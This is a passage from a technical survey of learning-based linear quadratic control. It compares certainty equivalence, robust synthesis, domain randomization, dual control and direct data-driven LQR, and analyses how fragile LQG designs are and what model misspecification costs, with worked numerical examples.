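Fujinami and colleagues ran 500 simulations of a three-state system with all 18 entries of A and B unknown. Robust synthesis and domain randomization were the first to stabilize the system. As data accumulated, the median excess cost of domain randomization fell faster than that of robust synthesis and eventually matched that of certainty equivalence.

These results agree with the ranking in the theorems, but they are weak evidence for a fundamental gap. To design the robust controller, Fujinami and colleagues sampled 30 models from the ellipsoid and solved a convex problem for those, not for the whole ellipsoid. Thirty random points in 18 dimensions are not symmetric around the estimate, and this asymmetry alone can shift the gain by an amount of order ε. The slower convergence may therefore come from the sampling approximation.

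For domain randomization, Fujinami and colleagues used a gradient method that starts from the certainty-equivalent gain and takes 10,000 small steps to lower the average cost over sampled models. Each step leaves out any sampled model that the current gain fails to stabilize. This keeps the computation going, but an excluded model does not affect the gain until steps based on the other models produce a gain that stabilizes it. They had no proof that the method converges.

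Another test used a pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity. The controller had to keep it upright with little torque and incurred a fixed penalty of 50 for each step the pendulum leaned more than 45 degrees. At every step, it planned a short way ahead using either the estimated model or the average cost over 15 models sampled around that estimate. Over 100 seeds, averaging over the sampled models gave a lower cost when data were scarce, and the two methods performed alike when data were plentiful. An inaccurate model can underestimate the torque needed to keep the pendulum from falling, while a plan that works for all 15 models leaves some margin.

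The pendulum test is weaker evidence about the convergence rate than about scarce data. Fujinami and colleagues set the radius of the sampling region to 2/N, where N is the number of experiments. The estimation error normally shrinks only as 1/√N, so the sampled models soon lie much closer to the estimate than the true system does. This choice of radius therefore makes domain randomization almost identical to certainty equivalence as N grows. The test also omitted a robust controller because robust synthesis is hard to compute for nonlinear systems.

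Later work fills in some of the missing theory about computation. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that a gradient method converges when the average is taken over a fixed sample of models. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that lowers the average cost at every iteration while keeping all the sampled models stable. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) aims to make better use of parallel computing, which is one of the main reasons domain randomization is popular in robotics. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) proves convergence for controllers that also use past measurements.

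A controller that stabilizes every sampled model may not stabilize the models in between. *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (Modares, 2026) adds a certificate of stability for the whole set of models while minimizing the average cost.

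## Designs that allow for error without assuming the worst

A controller can stabilize every plausible model without minimizing the worst-case cost over them. Several designs therefore require stability for the whole confidence set but measure cost on more typical models. The aim is to stabilize the system as early as robust synthesis does while keeping the cost close to that of certainty equivalence.

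### Average cost with certified stability

Modares adds a stability certificate to domain randomization by allowing only gains that provably stabilize every model in the set, including those not sampled.

A common way to prove this is to find a region around the target that shrinks at every step under every model. Such a region may not exist even when all the models are stable. Modares gives this example, without control:

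x₁' = 0.4 x₁ + (1 − η) x₂,  x₂' = η x₁ + 0.4 x₂,

where η is an unknown constant between 0 and 1. The system is stable for every η, with eigenvalues no larger than 0.9. But if η alternated between 0 and 1, some deviations would grow by 30% every two steps. A region that shrank under both models would make this growth impossible, so there is no such region. The proof fails because it also has to cover models that change from step to step, while the true η is fixed. Modares avoids the problem by dividing the range of η into four pieces and finding a separate region for each.

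For fixed regions, the stability requirement becomes a list of linear inequalities on the gain. The algorithm then improves the gain in steps. Each new gain stabilizes every model in the set and does not raise the average cost over a fixed sample of models.

Modares tested the method on a system with three state variables, in which two couplings could each lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.95. The largest eigenvalue anywhere in the set was 0.98 under the certified gain, 1.13 under the certainty-equivalent gain for the center of the set, and 1.11 under a gain from ordinary domain randomization. The domain-randomized gain stabilized all 20,000 sampled models but failed when both couplings were large, a case the sampling distribution almost never produced. The certified gain's average cost was 8.2% higher.

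This simulation does not show how often each design would fail in practice, because the true system is stable even without control. The data also did little to narrow the set. Modares builds the set in a companion paper by discarding models that could explain the recorded data only with implausible noise. After 100 steps, the ranges for the two couplings were as wide as initially assumed, and the bounds on the noise variances were 8 to 68 times too high. The 8.2% therefore comes mostly from guarding against a wide range assumed in advance.

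### Treating a constant error as changing noise

Another approach is to design the controller as if the model changed randomly at every step. Gravell and Summers (2020), in *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise*, estimate the variance of the model error with a bootstrap, then find the optimal controller for a system whose coefficients vary independently from step to step with that variance. This variation is called multiplicative noise because it multiplies the state and the input.

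In the running example, if a has mean â and variance v at each step, the Riccati equation gains one term:

P = Q + vP + â²PR/(R + P).

The extra term strengthens the feedback. Uncertainty about b weakens it slightly, which moves the running example closer to instability.

The multiplicative-noise design is as easy to compute as certainty equivalence, but it can greatly underestimate the danger of a constant error. It assumes that errors change independently and so partly cancel over time, whereas a constant error pushes in the same direction at every step. Suppose the estimate is 1.05 and a is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.00 and 1.10, a standard deviation of 0.029. The multiplicative-noise gain is −0.107, almost the same as the certainty-equivalent gain of −0.106. If a is 1.10, the multiplicative-noise gain has a cost of about 910, while domain randomization over the same interval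 gives a gain of −0.140 and a cost of 262. The multiplicative-noise design would produce that gain only with an assumed standard deviation of about 0.195, nearly seven times the real one.

The formal guarantee is similarly weak for constant errors. The design ensures that

(â + k)² + v < 1,

which keeps the variance of the state finite if a really does change at random. But this condition alone guarantees stability only for constant errors up to about v/2, or 0.0004 here.

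Gravell and Summers found in simulations that their controller could significantly outperform certainty equivalence in expected regret and in measures of the risk of high regret. How much the method helps depends on how large the assumed variance is relative to the system's stability margin.

### Inputs that steer and explore

Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, minimize the cost on the estimated model while requiring stability for every model in an ellipsoid around it. This resembles the program of Dean and colleagues with γ fixed at 0.999 and has the same weakness, since a controller that meets the requirement can still be barely stable on some models. Umenberger and Schön use the shape of the ellipsoid, while Dean and colleagues bound the errors in A and B separately.

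The shape of the uncertainty set can matter a great deal. Suppose both a and b are unknown in the running example, and the data come from operation with a gain of −0.106 and exploration noise of variance 0.01. After N steps, the standard error is about 1.1/√N for a and 10/√N for b, but only 0.33/√N for the closed-loop coefficient a − 0.106b, because the errors in a and b largely cancel. Bounding a and b separately misses this cancellation and allows for a closed-loop error 6.6 times as large, so the gain of −0.106 needs more than 40 times as much data to pass the stability test.

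Umenberger and Schön also choose the inputs so that they produce useful data. Control engineers call this dual control, a problem that Feldbaum formulated in 1960. The method divides the T steps of operation into a first phase of T₁ steps and a second phase in which the engineer can use the new data. It plans controllers K₁ and K₂ for both phases together by minimizing

T₁ × C(K₁, θ̂) + (T − T₁) × C(K₂, θ̂).

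K₁ must stabilize every model in the current ellipsoid. K₂ only has to stabilize the models in the smaller ellipsoid that the engineer can expect after the first phase. A matrix D describes the ellipsoid, with larger entries for more precise knowledge, and the first phase should increase it to about

D + (T₁/(σ²c)) × E[z zᵀ],

where z is the state and input under K₁, and c depends on the confidence level. Making z vary more in a poorly known direction shrinks the ellipsoid there. This is worthwhile if the uncertainty in that direction is what prevents K₂ from using the certainty-equivalent controller. The program therefore targets the parameters that stand in the way of better control, instead of trying to learn the whole model equally well.

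Umenberger and Schön keep the problem convex by assuming that the estimate will not change and by replacing the expected ellipsoid with a slightly larger one. The engineer still has to search over one number. Because of the first assumption, exploration has no value in the program once the certainty-equivalent controller passes the stability test. Better estimates would still lower the true cost, but the objective does not include that benefit.

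Umenberger and Schön's earlier method with Ferizbegovic and Hjalmarsson, *Robust Exploration in Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), minimizes the worst-case cost. It explores the parameters to which that cost is most sensitive, as long as exploring lowers the cost. The paper reports better performance and robustness than alternative methods in simulation and on a servomechanism with hardware in the loop. Umenberger and Schön later minimized the cost on the estimated model instead, because worst-case designs can be conservative in practice.

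In a test on a system with two state variables, the new method started with data from ten six-step experiments and then controlled the system for 100 steps. Over 1,000 repetitions, the dual controller had a lower total cost than both the same robustly stabilized design without deliberate exploration and a version that added random noise to the input. The random noise slightly lowered the cost in the second phase, but by less than the exploration added.

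The comparison is evidence for targeted exploration, but it does not show how much the stability requirement improves or worsens performance. It included neither plain certainty equivalence nor a worst-case design, and the system was stable without control.

### Designing directly from data

Direct data-driven control skips the estimation of A and B. With one state variable, suppose the engineer has T recorded transitions and gives each one a weight gₜ so that

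Σ gₜ xₜ = 1 and Σ gₜ uₜ = k.

Applying the same weights to the next states gives

Σ gₜ xₜ₊₁ = a + bk + Σ gₜ wₜ.

Without noise, this equals the closed-loop coefficient for the gain k. The engineer can therefore look for the best controller by optimizing the weights, without knowing a or b. De Persis and Tesi turned this idea into a semidefinite program that returns the optimal LQR gain if the data are free of noise and the inputs are varied enough. The certainty-equivalent version runs the same program on noisy data as if they were clean.

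*Noise Sensitivity of the Semidefinite Programs for Direct Data-Driven LQR* (Zeng, Bako and Ozay, 2024) proves that this version returns a gain of zero with probability one, however small the noise is. With n state variables and p inputs, the result applies when there are at least (n + p)(n + 1) + n transitions, which is five for one state and one input.

The reason is that noisy data allow weights that satisfy three equations at once:

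Σ gₜ xₜ = 1, Σ gₜ uₜ = 0, Σ gₜ xₜ₊₁ = 0.

These weights combine the recorded noise so that it cancels the system's own dynamics. The resulting controller therefore appears to remove every deviation in one step without using any input. No controller could have a lower cost, so the program selects it. But future noise will not cancel the dynamics, so a gain of zero leaves the running example unstable.

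De Persis and Tesi gave a condition under which the program's gain stabilizes the system despite noise. Zeng and colleagues show that this condition fails with probability one if the system is unstable without control.

Identify-then-design certainty equivalence does not have this defect, because the weights in least squares cannot be chosen to exploit the noise. For a given k, its prediction of the closed loop, â + b̂k, corresponds to the smallest weights that satisfy the first pair of equations. With these weights, the noise tends to average out. If the noise is small, so is the model error, and the Riccati gain changes only slightly. Some other direct formulations reproduce the identify-then-design controller and, as Zeng and colleagues note, keep its good statistical properties. The defect comes from this particular program rather than from treating an estimate as exact.

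A common remedy is regularization, here a penalty on large weights. But with T transitions and noise of variance σ², the squared weights needed to cancel the dynamics add up to only about a²/(σ²T). In the running example, after 1,000 transitions, this sum is 0.0011 with unit noise and 11 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. A fixed penalty can therefore help when noise is low and data are limited, but its effect disappears as data accumulate. Zeng and colleagues proved that the regularized gain also converges to zero, so more data eventually make the controller worse.

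*Data-Driven Stochastic LQR Control with Probabilistic Guarantees and Uncertainty Refinement* (Modares, Charalambous and Modares, 2026) bounds the error that noise in the recorded data could introduce into the design. The method finds a controller by solving a convex program. If the program has a solution, the controller stabilizes the true system with a stated probability and comes with a performance guarantee. Many earlier direct methods check stability only after the design is finished.

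One version of the program uses the recorded trajectory unchanged, and another first averages the data against earlier signals. As the data grow, the uncertainty stays proportional to the signal in the first version but becomes negligible relative to it in the second. The simpler program fails because it is free to exploit individual noise values, and averaging limits that freedom. The guarantees require known noise covariances and a Gaussian prior for the system matrices. In simulations with noisy measurements, Modares and colleagues report that their controller approached the ideal optimum and outperformed existing data-driven methods.

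### A known model with uncertain disturbances

Two other methods from 2026 address uncertainty about the disturbances and take A and B as given. Their guarantees do not apply when A and B are estimated. An error in the estimate â adds (a − â)x to the next state, and this term grows with the state, so no fixed noise distribution can represent it.

Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, asks whether a controller tuned on a few recorded disturbance sequences will also perform well on new ones. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee that holds with a stated probability. The engineer fixes a probability distribution over closed-loop responses in advance and uses the data to choose a new one. For Gaussian disturbances with mean zero and n recorded sequences, the average true cost under the new distribution is, with probability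 at least 1 − δ, no more than

average cost on the data + 2 √( S (D_KL + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

D_KL measures how far the new distribution is from the original, and S measures how strongly the closed loop amplifies disturbances. Minimizing the bound therefore discourages both overfitting and sensitive controllers. The engineer then uses the mean response as the controller. An extra term in the bound accounts for errors in the estimated noise covariance.

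Herceg tested this on a system with two state variables over ten steps, where the response has 110 free parameters. The table gives the average cost on new disturbances over 20 repetitions. Ridge regression adds a simple penalty on large parameters.

| Recorded sequences | Direct fit | Ridge regression | PAC-Bayesian design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 164 | 4.96 | 3.22 |
| 20 | 84 | 4.47 | 3.23 |
| 40 | 4.08 | 3.69 | 3.24 |
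| 100 | 3.40 | 3.32 | 3.23 |
| 400 | 3.19 | 3.18 | 3.18 |

The method prevents severe overfitting when there are few sequences. However, the disturbances in this test were independent with mean zero, so by the certainty equivalence theorem the ordinary LQR controller for the known model would have been optimal without using any recorded disturbances. The comparison does not include that controller. The certificate is more relevant when disturbances are correlated over time in an unknown way, which the theory also covers.

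Martin and Belgioioso minimize the worst cost over all zero-mean noise distributions within a radius ρ of the observed one. The radius is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the set contains the true distribution, the relative excess cost is at most

2ρ(2β + ρ)/s,

where β is the largest standard deviation of the observed noise in any direction, and s is the smallest variance of the true noise. For large ρ, the bound grows quadratically. With β = s = 1 and a radius of 0.1, it allows an excess of 42%.

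The number of samples that the theory requires to guarantee a relative excess of at most ε grows as 1/εᵈ, where d is the number of noise values over the whole control period. With ten noise values, halving ε multiplies the required number of samples by about a thousand.

Martin and Belgioioso's simulations suggest that this is too pessimistic. They controlled a system with two state variables using noisy measurements of one of them, so the best controller depended on the noise covariance. With 50 or 100 samples, a small amount of robustness lowered the true cost. With much larger samples, the cost rose steadily as the robustness radius increased.

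## Control from partial, noisy measurements

So far, the controller has known the whole state exactly. Real sensors often measure only some of the state variables, and with noise. Linear quadratic Gaussian control (LQG) adds such a sensor to the LQR problem:

x' = A x + B u + w,  y = C x + v.

Here y is the measurement, v is the sensor noise, and both noises are Gaussian with covariances W and V. The controller must choose u from past measurements and inputs. Certainty equivalence again has a quadratic bound, but a small model error can do far more damage than in LQR.

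### A state estimator and a gain

The optimal LQG controller has two parts. A Kalman filter keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and updates it at every step:

x̂' = A x̂ + B u + F (y − C x̂).

The first two terms predict the next state from the model. The last term corrects the prediction using the innovation, the difference between the actual measurement and the expected one. The controller then applies the LQR gain to the estimate as if it were the true state, giving the input u = K x̂.

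The filter gain F comes from a second Riccati equation, whose solution S is the covariance of the prediction error:

S = W + A S Aᵀ − A S Cᵀ (C S Cᵀ + V)⁻¹ C S Aᵀ,

F = A S Cᵀ (C S Cᵀ + V)⁻¹.

The equation for S is the control Riccati equation with W and V in place of the cost weights Q and R. In the running example, sensor noise of variance 1 gives S ≈ 1.69 and F ≈ 0.66. The lowest achievable cost rises from 112.4 to 133.6. More than half of this increase, 12.5, would remain with a perfect sensor, because this version of the controller uses measurements only up to the previous step.

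If the model is correct, the estimation error shrinks to a − F = 0.39 of its size at each step, whatever the input. The engineer can therefore design the filter and the gain separately. If the model is wrong, the filter mispredicts the effects of the state and the input, so the estimation error depends on both. The gain then acts on that error. In the running example, the controller designed for a = 1.05 stabilizes the system for a up to 1.106 with exact measurements of the current state. The limit falls to 1.098 with sensor noise of variance 1, and to 1.069 with variance 1,000.

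### No guaranteed margin

Control engineers describe robustness partly by the gain margin, the factor by which the effect of the input can change before the closed loop becomes unstable. In continuous time, every LQR controller has a guaranteed margin, but John Doyle showed in 1978 that LQG controllers have no such guarantee. For any change in the input's effect, however small, there is an LQG problem whose optimal controller no longer stabilizes the system after that change.

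Doyle's result is compatible with a theorem of Mania and colleagues, who proved that the excess cost of certainty equivalence is quadratic in the model error for LQG as well. They knew of no earlier bound on the excess cost for LQG. As they explain, their theorem concerns one LQG problem at a time, while Doyle's result concerns all of them at once. For any given system, a small enough error causes only a quadratic loss, but no single error level is small enough for every system.

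Their theorem requires the model error ε to be at most

(1 − γ²)² / (τ⁴ Γ¹¹ ‖Q‖),

and its bound on the excess cost contains the factor

Γ²⁶ τ¹⁰ / (1 − γ²)⁵ × ε².

Here τ, γ and Γ are defined as in their LQR theorem, but now also cover the filter and its estimation error. With their scaling, Γ is at least 2, so Γ²⁶ is at least 67 million. If the slowest deviation keeps 99% of its size at each step, 1/(1 − γ²)⁵ exceeds 300 million. Both factors can be arbitrarily large, and the allowed error can be arbitrarily small.

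The theorem also requires a different definition of model error. Input and measurement data cannot determine the state's coordinates, because changing the coordinates does not change the measurements a model predicts. Mania and colleagues therefore compare the estimated and true systems after choosing matching coordinates. They also assume that the engineer has an estimate of the filter gain.

### Robust designs for LQG

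*Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (Zheng, Furieri and colleagues, 2020) extends the robust method of Dean and colleagues to LQG. Their method avoids the problem of coordinates by estimating how measurements respond to inputs, without a model of the state. It uses least squares on one run of N steps to estimate the first T values of the response to a single input pulse. The model error ε is the largest error in this response at any frequency.

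The engineer then chooses the closed loop's responses to noise, as in system level synthesis. The controller stabilizes every plant within the error bound ε if the amplification from sensor noise to input is at most 1/ε. As in the LQR case, the solver minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case cost. Let U be the amplification from sensor noise to input under the optimal controller. If ε is below 1/(5U), the relative excess cost is at most 20εU plus other terms proportional to ε. With enough data, this bound falls roughly as 1/√N.

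This guarantee covers only plants that are stable without control, so it excludes the running example. Two unstable plants with nearly equal coefficients can have very different responses. After a single pulse, the difference between the responses for a = 1.05 and a = 1.04 grows exponentially, so no finite ε bounds it.

Zhang, Ukil and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty*, removed this restriction by writing the plant as a ratio of two stable responses. For the running example, with z⁻¹ standing for a delay of one step, the ratio is

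z⁻¹ / (1 − a z⁻¹).

Changing a from 1.05 to 1.04 changes the denominator by only 0.01 z⁻¹, so a small ε describes the difference. The method covers unstable plants, but to collect the data, the engineer must already have a controller that stabilizes the plant.

Zhang and colleagues report an excess cost of order √(log T / T) for a run of T steps. The bound printed in their main theorem does not establish that rate. It contains a product of two norms that normally exceeds 1, so the bound on excess cost stays positive even when the model error is zero. They also say that the faster rate of certainty equivalence is a result for LQR only, although the theorem of Mania and colleagues covers LQG.

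As in the LQR case, the linear rates of both robust designs are only upper bounds.

### A limit for every method

In April 2026, *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* gave a lower bound that applies to certainty equivalence and robust synthesis alike. For any method that turns data from N experiments into a fixed linear controller, some system very close to the true one has an expected excess cost of at least

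(1/4) × trace(H·FI⁻¹) / N.

In this formula, the cost Hessian H is the full matrix of second derivatives, which is twice the H used earlier for LQR. FI is again the Fisher information from one experiment.

If the engineer estimates the model by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the recorded data most probable, the suboptimality of the certainty-equivalent controller approaches (1/2) × trace(H·FI⁻¹) / N, excluding datasets that produce an unstable controller. For large N, therefore, no method can improve on certainty equivalence by more than a factor of two. The corresponding factor in Fujinami and colleagues' result for LQR was eight.

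The bound also applies to methods that feed past measurements into the controller, a common remedy in reinforcement learning. It does not cover controllers that keep learning during operation, and it assumes that the model class contains the true system.

The proof starts from an extension of the exact cost identity for LQR. Suppose a controller applies K x̂ plus some extra input d, where x̂ is the estimate from the correct Kalman filter. Completing the square again shows that the excess cost is the long-run average of

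dᵀ (R + BᵀPB) d.

Every stabilizing linear controller has this form, with d equal to the innovations passed through some stable filter. This filter is the Youla parameter, and it is zero for the optimal controller. Under the correct model the innovations are independent from step to step, so the average is easy to compute. With one input and one measurement, if the filter multiplies the innovation from k steps ago by hₖ, the excess cost is

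(R + BᵀPB) (C S Cᵀ + V) × (h₁² + h₂² + …).

The excess cost is therefore exactly quadratic in the Youla parameter, so the control problem becomes estimating an unknown response with small squared error. The rest of the proof follows the LQR case, applying the Van Trees inequality to the optimal response at each frequency and summing the resulting bounds to get the trace.

The weight on errors at each frequency depends on the learned controller, which complicates the proof. It is enough to consider datasets for which the learned controller is close to optimal, because a method that often returns a controller far from optimal already has a high excess cost and so satisfies the bound.

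### A Doyle-type example

*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* applies the bound to a discrete-time system inspired by Doyle's:

x₁' = 2x₁ + x₂ + w,  x₂' = 2x₂ + θu + w,  y = x₁ + v.

The same noise w, with variance 1, enters both equations. The cost per step is (x₁ + x₂)² + σu², and the sensor noise has variance σ. Everything is known except θ, whose true value is 1.

As σ approaches zero, the optimal cost approaches 29, but the cost Hessian grows without bound:

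H ≈ 2048 σ^(−3/2).

A small error ε in θ therefore costs about 1024 σ^(−3/2) ε².

The power −3/2 comes from the interaction of two slow modes, one in the controller and one in the Kalman filter. If x₁ = c, x₂ = −c and u = c, the state never changes and x₁ + x₂ stays at zero. The only cost is σc² per step, so removing the deviation reduces the cost very little when σ is small. The optimal controller therefore leaves a share of about 1 − √σ of the deviation in place at each step. The Kalman filter's mode is equally slow, and when θ is wrong, errors in it feed into the controller's slow mode. Either mode alone would produce only σ^(−1/2).

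With σ = 0.0001, H is about 2 billion. If the controller could measure the whole state exactly, H would be 9/√σ, or 900. Even then, the system would become unstable if the effect of the input grew by more than about 1%, because discrete-time LQR has no guaranteed margin either. With the noisy measurement of x₁, the limit is about σ/8, or 0.0012%.

So a better sensor can make it harder to learn a good controller. But the example does not isolate the effect of the sensor, because σ is also the weight on the input. Without sensor noise or an input penalty, the optimal design becomes very aggressive.

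The paper calls the example contrived, but reports similar sensitivity in systems that respond strongly to inputs in some directions and weakly in others. The sensitivity also appears in a variant that is stable without control, where the Hessian is about 2.53 σ^(−3/2), which is 800 times smaller but grows at the same rate.

### Fictitious noise

A standard remedy, which Doyle and Stein described in 1979, is to design the Kalman filter as if the system had more noise than it does. If the added noise enters through the input, the filter relies less on its prediction of the input's effect, which an error in θ makes inaccurate.

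In the Doyle-type example, the LQR gain is fragile too, so putting an extra weight on x₁² in the cost used for the design helps. The table shows the effect of both additions for σ = 0.0001. The third column shows how far the true θ can be from the value used in the design before the system becomes unstable. The last column shows the cost under the original objective if the design value is correct.

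| Added noise variance | Added weight on x₁² | Tolerated difference in θ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.05% to +0.0012% | 30.4 |
| 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.5% to +0.11% | 38.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.3% to +0.05% | 51.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.1% to +2.1% | 116 |

Small additions to both parts of the design widen the upper limit by a factor of more than 90 and raise the cost by 8. Adding a lot of noise to the filter alone raises the cost more and gives less protection, because the gain remains fragile.

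Designing with fictitious noise makes the controller suboptimal for the original objective. If the amount of noise is fixed, the extra cost remains however accurate the estimate of θ becomes. To approach the optimum, the engineer has to reduce the noise as data accumulate, which makes the design fragile again. H∞ control serves the same purpose by limiting the worst-case amplification of disturbances instead of the average cost.

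### Before and after the burn-in

The lower bound holds only after a burn-in that depends on the system, the experiments and the class of allowed controllers. No attempt was made to make this burn-in tight. In a small enough neighborhood of systems, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data has bounded excess cost on every system, so it can be hard to beat when there is little data.

Suppose the typical error in the estimate of θ is 0.03% in the Doyle-type example with σ = 0.0001. Certainty equivalence then fails to stabilize the system about half the time, because almost any underestimate of θ makes the closed loop unstable. The design in the second row of the table almost never fails, and its cost is only about 8 above the optimum.

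To reduce the failure rate of certainty equivalence to 2.5%, the engineer needs an error of about 0.0006%, which takes more than 2,000 times as much data. With that much data, the controller's typical excess cost is only about 0.04. In this example, fragility therefore matters mainly for stability, because the huge Hessian multiplies an error that must already be tiny before the engineer can use the controller.

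Once there are enough data for the lower bound to apply, fragility affects robust design too. For a very small excess cost, the data requirement of a robust method depends on the same H and FI as that of certainty equivalence, so the robust method can reduce the requirement by at most half. It can still reach a stable controller with a moderate excess cost using fewer data. The lower bound concerns only the data needed for near-optimal performance, which is separate from the data needed for stability.

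### A system that first responds the wrong way

Some systems first respond to an input in the opposite direction to their eventual response. Engineers call them non-minimum-phase systems, and they are hard to control because the early measurements are misleading. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* studies this one:

x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w₁,  x₂' = θx₁ + x₂ + u + w₂,  y = x₂ − ξx₁ + v.

The unknown parameter θ has a true value of zero, so x₁ acts like a position and x₂ like a velocity. If a single push raises the velocity by 1, the measurement first jumps to 1, then falls by ξ at every step as the position grows. With ξ = 0.1, it crosses zero after ten steps and keeps falling. The smaller ξ is, the longer the wrong-way response lasts and the less information the sensor provides about the position.

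The paper assumes that the engineer collects data while running the optimal controller. As ξ approaches zero, the Hessian grows at least as fast as ξ⁻⁷, while the Fisher information per step and the optimal cost grow no faster than ξ⁻³. If they grow at exactly these rates, halving ξ has the following effects:

| Quantity | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cost Hessian | 128 |
| Fisher information per step | 8 |
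| Lower bound on excess cost | 16 |
| Optimal cost | 8 |
| Lower bound relative to optimal cost | 2 |

The data become more informative, but the controller's sensitivity grows much faster. Some increase in cost is expected, since the position cannot be observed when ξ is zero. But the cost also increases relative to the optimal cost, which shows that learning becomes harder even compared with controlling a known system of this kind.

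The paper's conclusion that the cost of learning dominates the cost of control goes further than the theorem. The theorem holds only after a burn-in that may grow as ξ shrinks, so it does not show that the cost of learning is larger at any particular amount of data.

### Choosing the sensor

In the Doyle-type example, the data stay about equally informative as σ shrinks. But the same change can make a controller more sensitive and the data less informative. The paper gives an example with the measurement

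y = x₁ + s x₂ + v,

where x₁' = θx₁ + x₂ and x₂' = x₂ + u, apart from noise, and the true θ is 1. As s grows, the optimal cost approaches 28, the Hessian grows as 86s, and the Fisher information per step falls as 18.6/s². The lower bound therefore grows as s³. Adding random inputs with a standard deviation of 100 makes the data about 950 times as informative, but the information still falls as 1/s², so more exploration only postpones the problem.

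If the engineer can choose the sensor, s becomes a design variable. With independent noise in the two state equations and s between 0 and 3, a larger s lowers both the optimal cost and the sensitivity to θ but makes θ harder to estimate. The paper minimizes the sum of the optimal cost and trace(H·FI⁻¹)/N over s. The best s increases with the amount of data, because the difficulty of estimating θ matters less when data are plentiful. Computing the best s exactly requires the true θ, so the paper suggests using the worst θ from a plausible range.

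## Errors in the model that more data do not remove

The convergence rates for both design methods assume that the true system is one of the models the engineer can fit. The model error then comes only from noise and shrinks as 1/√N. But real systems have friction, delays and flexible parts that a small linear model leaves out. If no model in the chosen class equals the true system, the class is misspecified, and some error remains however much data the engineer collects.

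Model error that persists with more data does not automatically favor robust synthesis. The bound of Mania and colleagues depends only on the distance between the estimated and true matrices, whatever its cause. If the true system is linear and a distance η remains, certainty equivalence has an excess cost of order η², provided η is small enough. More data eventually satisfy that condition when noise is the only source of error, but cannot do so when the remaining η is too large.

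### The best wrong model

If the model class is misspecified, a maximum likelihood estimate converges to the model in the class that best predicts the data. That model depends on how the engineer collected the data.

Suppose that in the running example the actuator has lost half its strength. The true b is 0.5, but the engineer assumes b = 1 and estimates only a. With random inputs that do not depend on the state, the estimate converges to 1.05, the correct value of a. If the data come from feedback with a gain of −0.2, the next state is 1.05x − 0.1x plus noise. Under the assumption b = 1, the input would contribute −0.2x instead of −0.1x, so the estimate of a must rise to 1.15 to fit the data.

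| Source of the data | Estimate of a | Certainty-equivalent gain | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 1.05 | −0.106 | 2,015 |
| Feedback with gain −0.2 | 1.15 | −0.283 | 464 |

The lowest possible cost is 421, at a gain of −0.200. The engineer with the correct value of a has by far the worse controller, because the other engineer's error in a partly compensates for the wrong b. If the actuator had lost only a tenth of its strength, the gain of −0.106 would give a cost just 1.3 above the optimum.

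*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* gives an example in which a much smaller error is enough. It uses the Doyle-type system again, but the unknown θ is now the input's direct effect on the first state variable, and its true value is zero. The engineer assumes that the input's effect on the second variable is 1 + ε, when it is 1. The estimate of θ converges to the correct value, but the error in the assumed effect remains. The remaining excess cost is proportional to ε²H, where H is the cost Hessian from the original example, so it grows without bound as σ, which is both the sensor noise variance and the input weight, approaches zero.

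That formula holds only for very small ε. With σ = 0.0001, the controller fails to stabilize the system if the assumed entry is 0.002% too low. The earlier design with a little fictitious noise and extra state weight would tolerate this error. The assumed entry stays wrong however much data the engineer has, so this tolerance remains useful.

### Confidence sets around the wrong model

If the confidence set for robust synthesis reflects only sampling error, then as data accumulate it shrinks around the best-fitting model, which is still wrong. The next table shows the standard robust design for the weakened actuator, based on data from random inputs and only the last step of each ten-step experiment. The engineer still assumes b = 1, and the estimate of a is 1.05.

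| Experiments | 95% interval for a | Robust gain | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.997 to 1.103 | −0.200 | 421 |
| 1,000 | 1.033 to 1.067 | −0.136 | 549 |
| 10,000 | 1.045 to 1.055 | −0.115 | 933 |
| 100,000 | 1.048 to 1.052 | −0.109 | 1,431 |

With more data, the robust controller's cost rises toward 2,015, the cost of certainty equivalence. None of these uncertainty sets contains the true system, since they all fix b at 1. The robust controller is nearly optimal after 100 experiments only by coincidence, because the extra feedback it adds for uncertainty about a is about as much as the weak actuator requires.

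To get lasting protection, the engineer has to add an allowance for misspecification that does not shrink as data accumulate. If a is 1.05 and the engineer allows b to lie between 0.5 and 1, the robust gain is −0.200. This gain achieves the optimal cost of 421 if the actuator is at half strength. If the actuator is at full strength, the cost is 148 instead of 112. More data of the same kind will not reduce that difference while the allowance stays in place.

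The convex program of Dean and colleagues can include such an allowance in its error bounds. Its feedback argument uses only the size of the prediction error, so its stability guarantee also covers errors that change over time or depend nonlinearly on the state. In the running example with b = 1, a loop that keeps a share L of each deviation stays stable if the unmodeled term is smaller than (1 − L) times the state, with both measured by the square root of their summed squares. The certainty-equivalent gain of −0.106 tolerates an unmodeled term of up to 5.6% of the state, and the program's gain of −0.247 tolerates up to about 20%.

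The engineer cannot learn how large the allowance should be by fitting models within the class. In the actuator example, the prediction errors under random inputs are correlated with the input, so a careful engineer would notice the problem and estimate b as well. But that means moving to a larger class, which may also be misspecified. And if the experiments never excite some part of the system, the data contain no information about it. The engineer has to set the allowance using physical knowledge, tests under other conditions, or judgment.

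### When a slightly wrong model is still worth using

An engineer may deliberately choose a misspecified model, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* studies this choice for a controller that learns while it operates. The model is a weighted sum of fixed basis matrices, which might come from earlier data on related systems, and the controller estimates only the weights. Let m be the distance between the space of models this basis can represent and the space that the correct basis can represent.

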